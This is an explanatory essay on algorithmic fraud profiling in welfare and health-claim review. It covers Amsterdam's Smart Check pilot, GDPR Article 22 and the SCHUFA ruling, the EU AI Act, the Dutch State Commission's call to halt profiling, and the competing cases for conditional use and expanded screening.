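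Chance may explain part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the 800 women and 72 of the 800 men. The rate for women would be 22 percent higher, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the model treated both groups equally. The real counts may differ, but a pilot of this size could hardly show that a model was fair. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

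Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision was justified on effectiveness alone, since the tool was meant to reduce investigations but increased them. But the decision returned applicants to caseworkers who, according to the city's analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a choice. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, then postponed it several times.

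### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay loans, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

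The same reasoning could apply to a payer whose reviewers uphold nearly every flag. The court did not set a percentage, but the measured rate at which reviewers defer to a tool would be good evidence of how strongly they draw on it. A flag that stops payments would probably affect the claimant enough to count, but one that only leads someone to open a file may not.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, including healthcare. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed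 postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in private health insurance but does not expressly include private insurers' review of claims.

These duties also depend on how agencies classify their own systems. In *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026), the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism cites a study of 370 government algorithms by the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. The agencies that used the algorithms had rated only 13 as high-risk, and Algorithm Audit disputed those ratings.

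Australia's planned framework is less developed. The government agreed in late 2023 to consider common rules for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Those rules still did not exist in September 2026. From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. This may help claimants discover that software was involved, but it sets no limit on errors.

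In the United States, the rules depend on the type of insurance and the state. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, so a prediction about similar patients is not enough. Since January 2026, these plans and several other federally regulated payers have also had to give a specific reason for refusing prior authorization. California has required since January 2025 that a licensed professional, not an AI tool, make any refusal based on medical necessity.

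California's rule resembles an approve-only system, but it does not prevent a tool from recommending a refusal that a doctor then signs. Mello and colleagues note a similar gap in the federal standards for AI, which do not require Medicare Advantage plans to have a process for ensuring compliance. None of these laws requires a payer to measure how often its reviewers uphold wrong flags.

### The case for ending data-driven profiling

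The State Commission wants the Dutch government to stop its current and planned uses of data-driven profiling, which means selecting people based on patterns in data about their characteristics or behaviour. It recommends checking people at random or checking everyone instead. Its argument applies most directly to risk scores, and less to software that compares a medical bill with coverage rules.

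The commission argues that past data reflect past discrimination, that technical corrections alone cannot solve this, and that citizens often don't know they have been profiled. It also points out that testing one tool cannot reveal the combined burden of checks by several agencies. If five agencies each check 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of everyone else, a member of the first group has a 41 percent chance of at least one check, compared with about 10 percent for other people. Each agency may still consider its own tool proportionate.

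NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt. The commission set no end date. Before resuming, the government would have to show that profiling was necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects, and a central regulator would test each system in advance.

The commission's final report in June repeated the call (Delta, *Commission*). The MP Beckerman asked the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026), but the lower house rejected the motion on 16 June (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026). In July the interior minister, Heerma (2026), promised that the cabinet would respond to the profiling report and the final report together. He had already declined to make the commission's discrimination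 test compulsory for public bodies. About 40 public bodies had used it in six months (DutchNews, *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push*, 2026).

The commission's case is weakest on effectiveness. One of its members, Sennay Ghebreab, told the University of Amsterdam that research shows random sampling to be at least as effective as profiling. That can be true if the model is poor, but it is unlikely when invalid claims are rare and the tool has relevant information. In HMRC's pilot, more than half of the 4,183 matches were ineligible people. The same number of random checks would have found about 50, unless the travel records missed many others. However, HMRC looked for evidence about each person rather than scoring people by their resemblance to past offenders. Checking everyone can also be intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant's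 home.

### The cases for conditional use and for expansion

Other critics of past systems would allow profiling under tested conditions. Algorithm Audit accepts profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, if the system does not use protected characteristics such as gender. The Dutch student-grants agency, DUO, is taking a similar approach. Its earlier checks on grants for students living away from home fell disproportionately on those from migrant backgrounds, and the government apologised and repaid fines. DUO is now developing a new selection system, which will have an independent audit before use.

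Supporters of conditional use and the State Commission would both require evidence that a system is necessary and fair. They differ mainly over what happens to existing systems in the meantime. The commission would switch them off until the government has provided that evidence, whereas supporters of conditional use would let an agency keep using a system while testing and correcting it, even though a faulty system may harm people during that time.

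The case for expanding screening starts with the harm that unchecked payments cause. An overpayment that nobody notices for three years leaves the recipient with a much larger debt than one found in the first month. Amsterdam projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. In health care, an unnecessary operation can injure a patient as well as waste money. In an earlier letter, the Dutch government defended risk profiles by arguing that agencies have too few staff to check everyone.

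Targeted screening can also disturb fewer honest people. If 1 percent of claims are invalid, finding 8,000 invalid claims at random would take about 800,000 checks, 792,000 of them on valid claims. The tool in the earlier example found as many invalid claims while wrongly flagging 9,900 valid ones. This is a strong argument for using a good tool, but it assumes that each check does little harm and that reviewers correct the wrong flags. If reviewers uphold most of the wrong flags, expanding the screening also increases wrongful denials.

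### Evidence that could change minds

One experiment would inform all three positions. A payer could mix 5,000 claims flagged by its tool with 5,000 chosen at random and give them to independent examiners who did not know which group each claim came from. With the tool in the earlier example, the examiners should find about 2,235 invalid claims among the flagged claims and 50 among the random ones. If the two numbers were close, there would be little reason to accept the tool's risks. The payer could also use the random group to estimate the base rate of invalid claims, which it cannot do from past flags.

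If the tool had a large and lasting advantage and similar rates of wrongful denial across groups, that would answer the commission's doubts about effectiveness and some of its concerns about discrimination. It would not persuade someone who thinks selecting people by their resemblance to others is wrong in principle. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, objected to Smart Check partly for that reason.

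Supporters of conditional use should reconsider if agencies keep failing to meet the conditions. They already have some reason to do so because the Dutch tax authority failed data-protection checks. They should also worry if reviewers with enough time and full records still uphold a large share of the wrong flags planted to test them. If reviewers consistently catch almost all of these flags, lighter supervision might be enough.

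Those who favour expanding screening most need to know how many claims are wrongly denied after human review in a system already operating at full scale. They also need to know how many invalid claims the next group of checks would find. Under Robodebt, earlier checks had probably found most of the overpaid money. If a random sample of unflagged claims turns up very few invalid ones, more screening will mostly reach people who have done nothing wrong.
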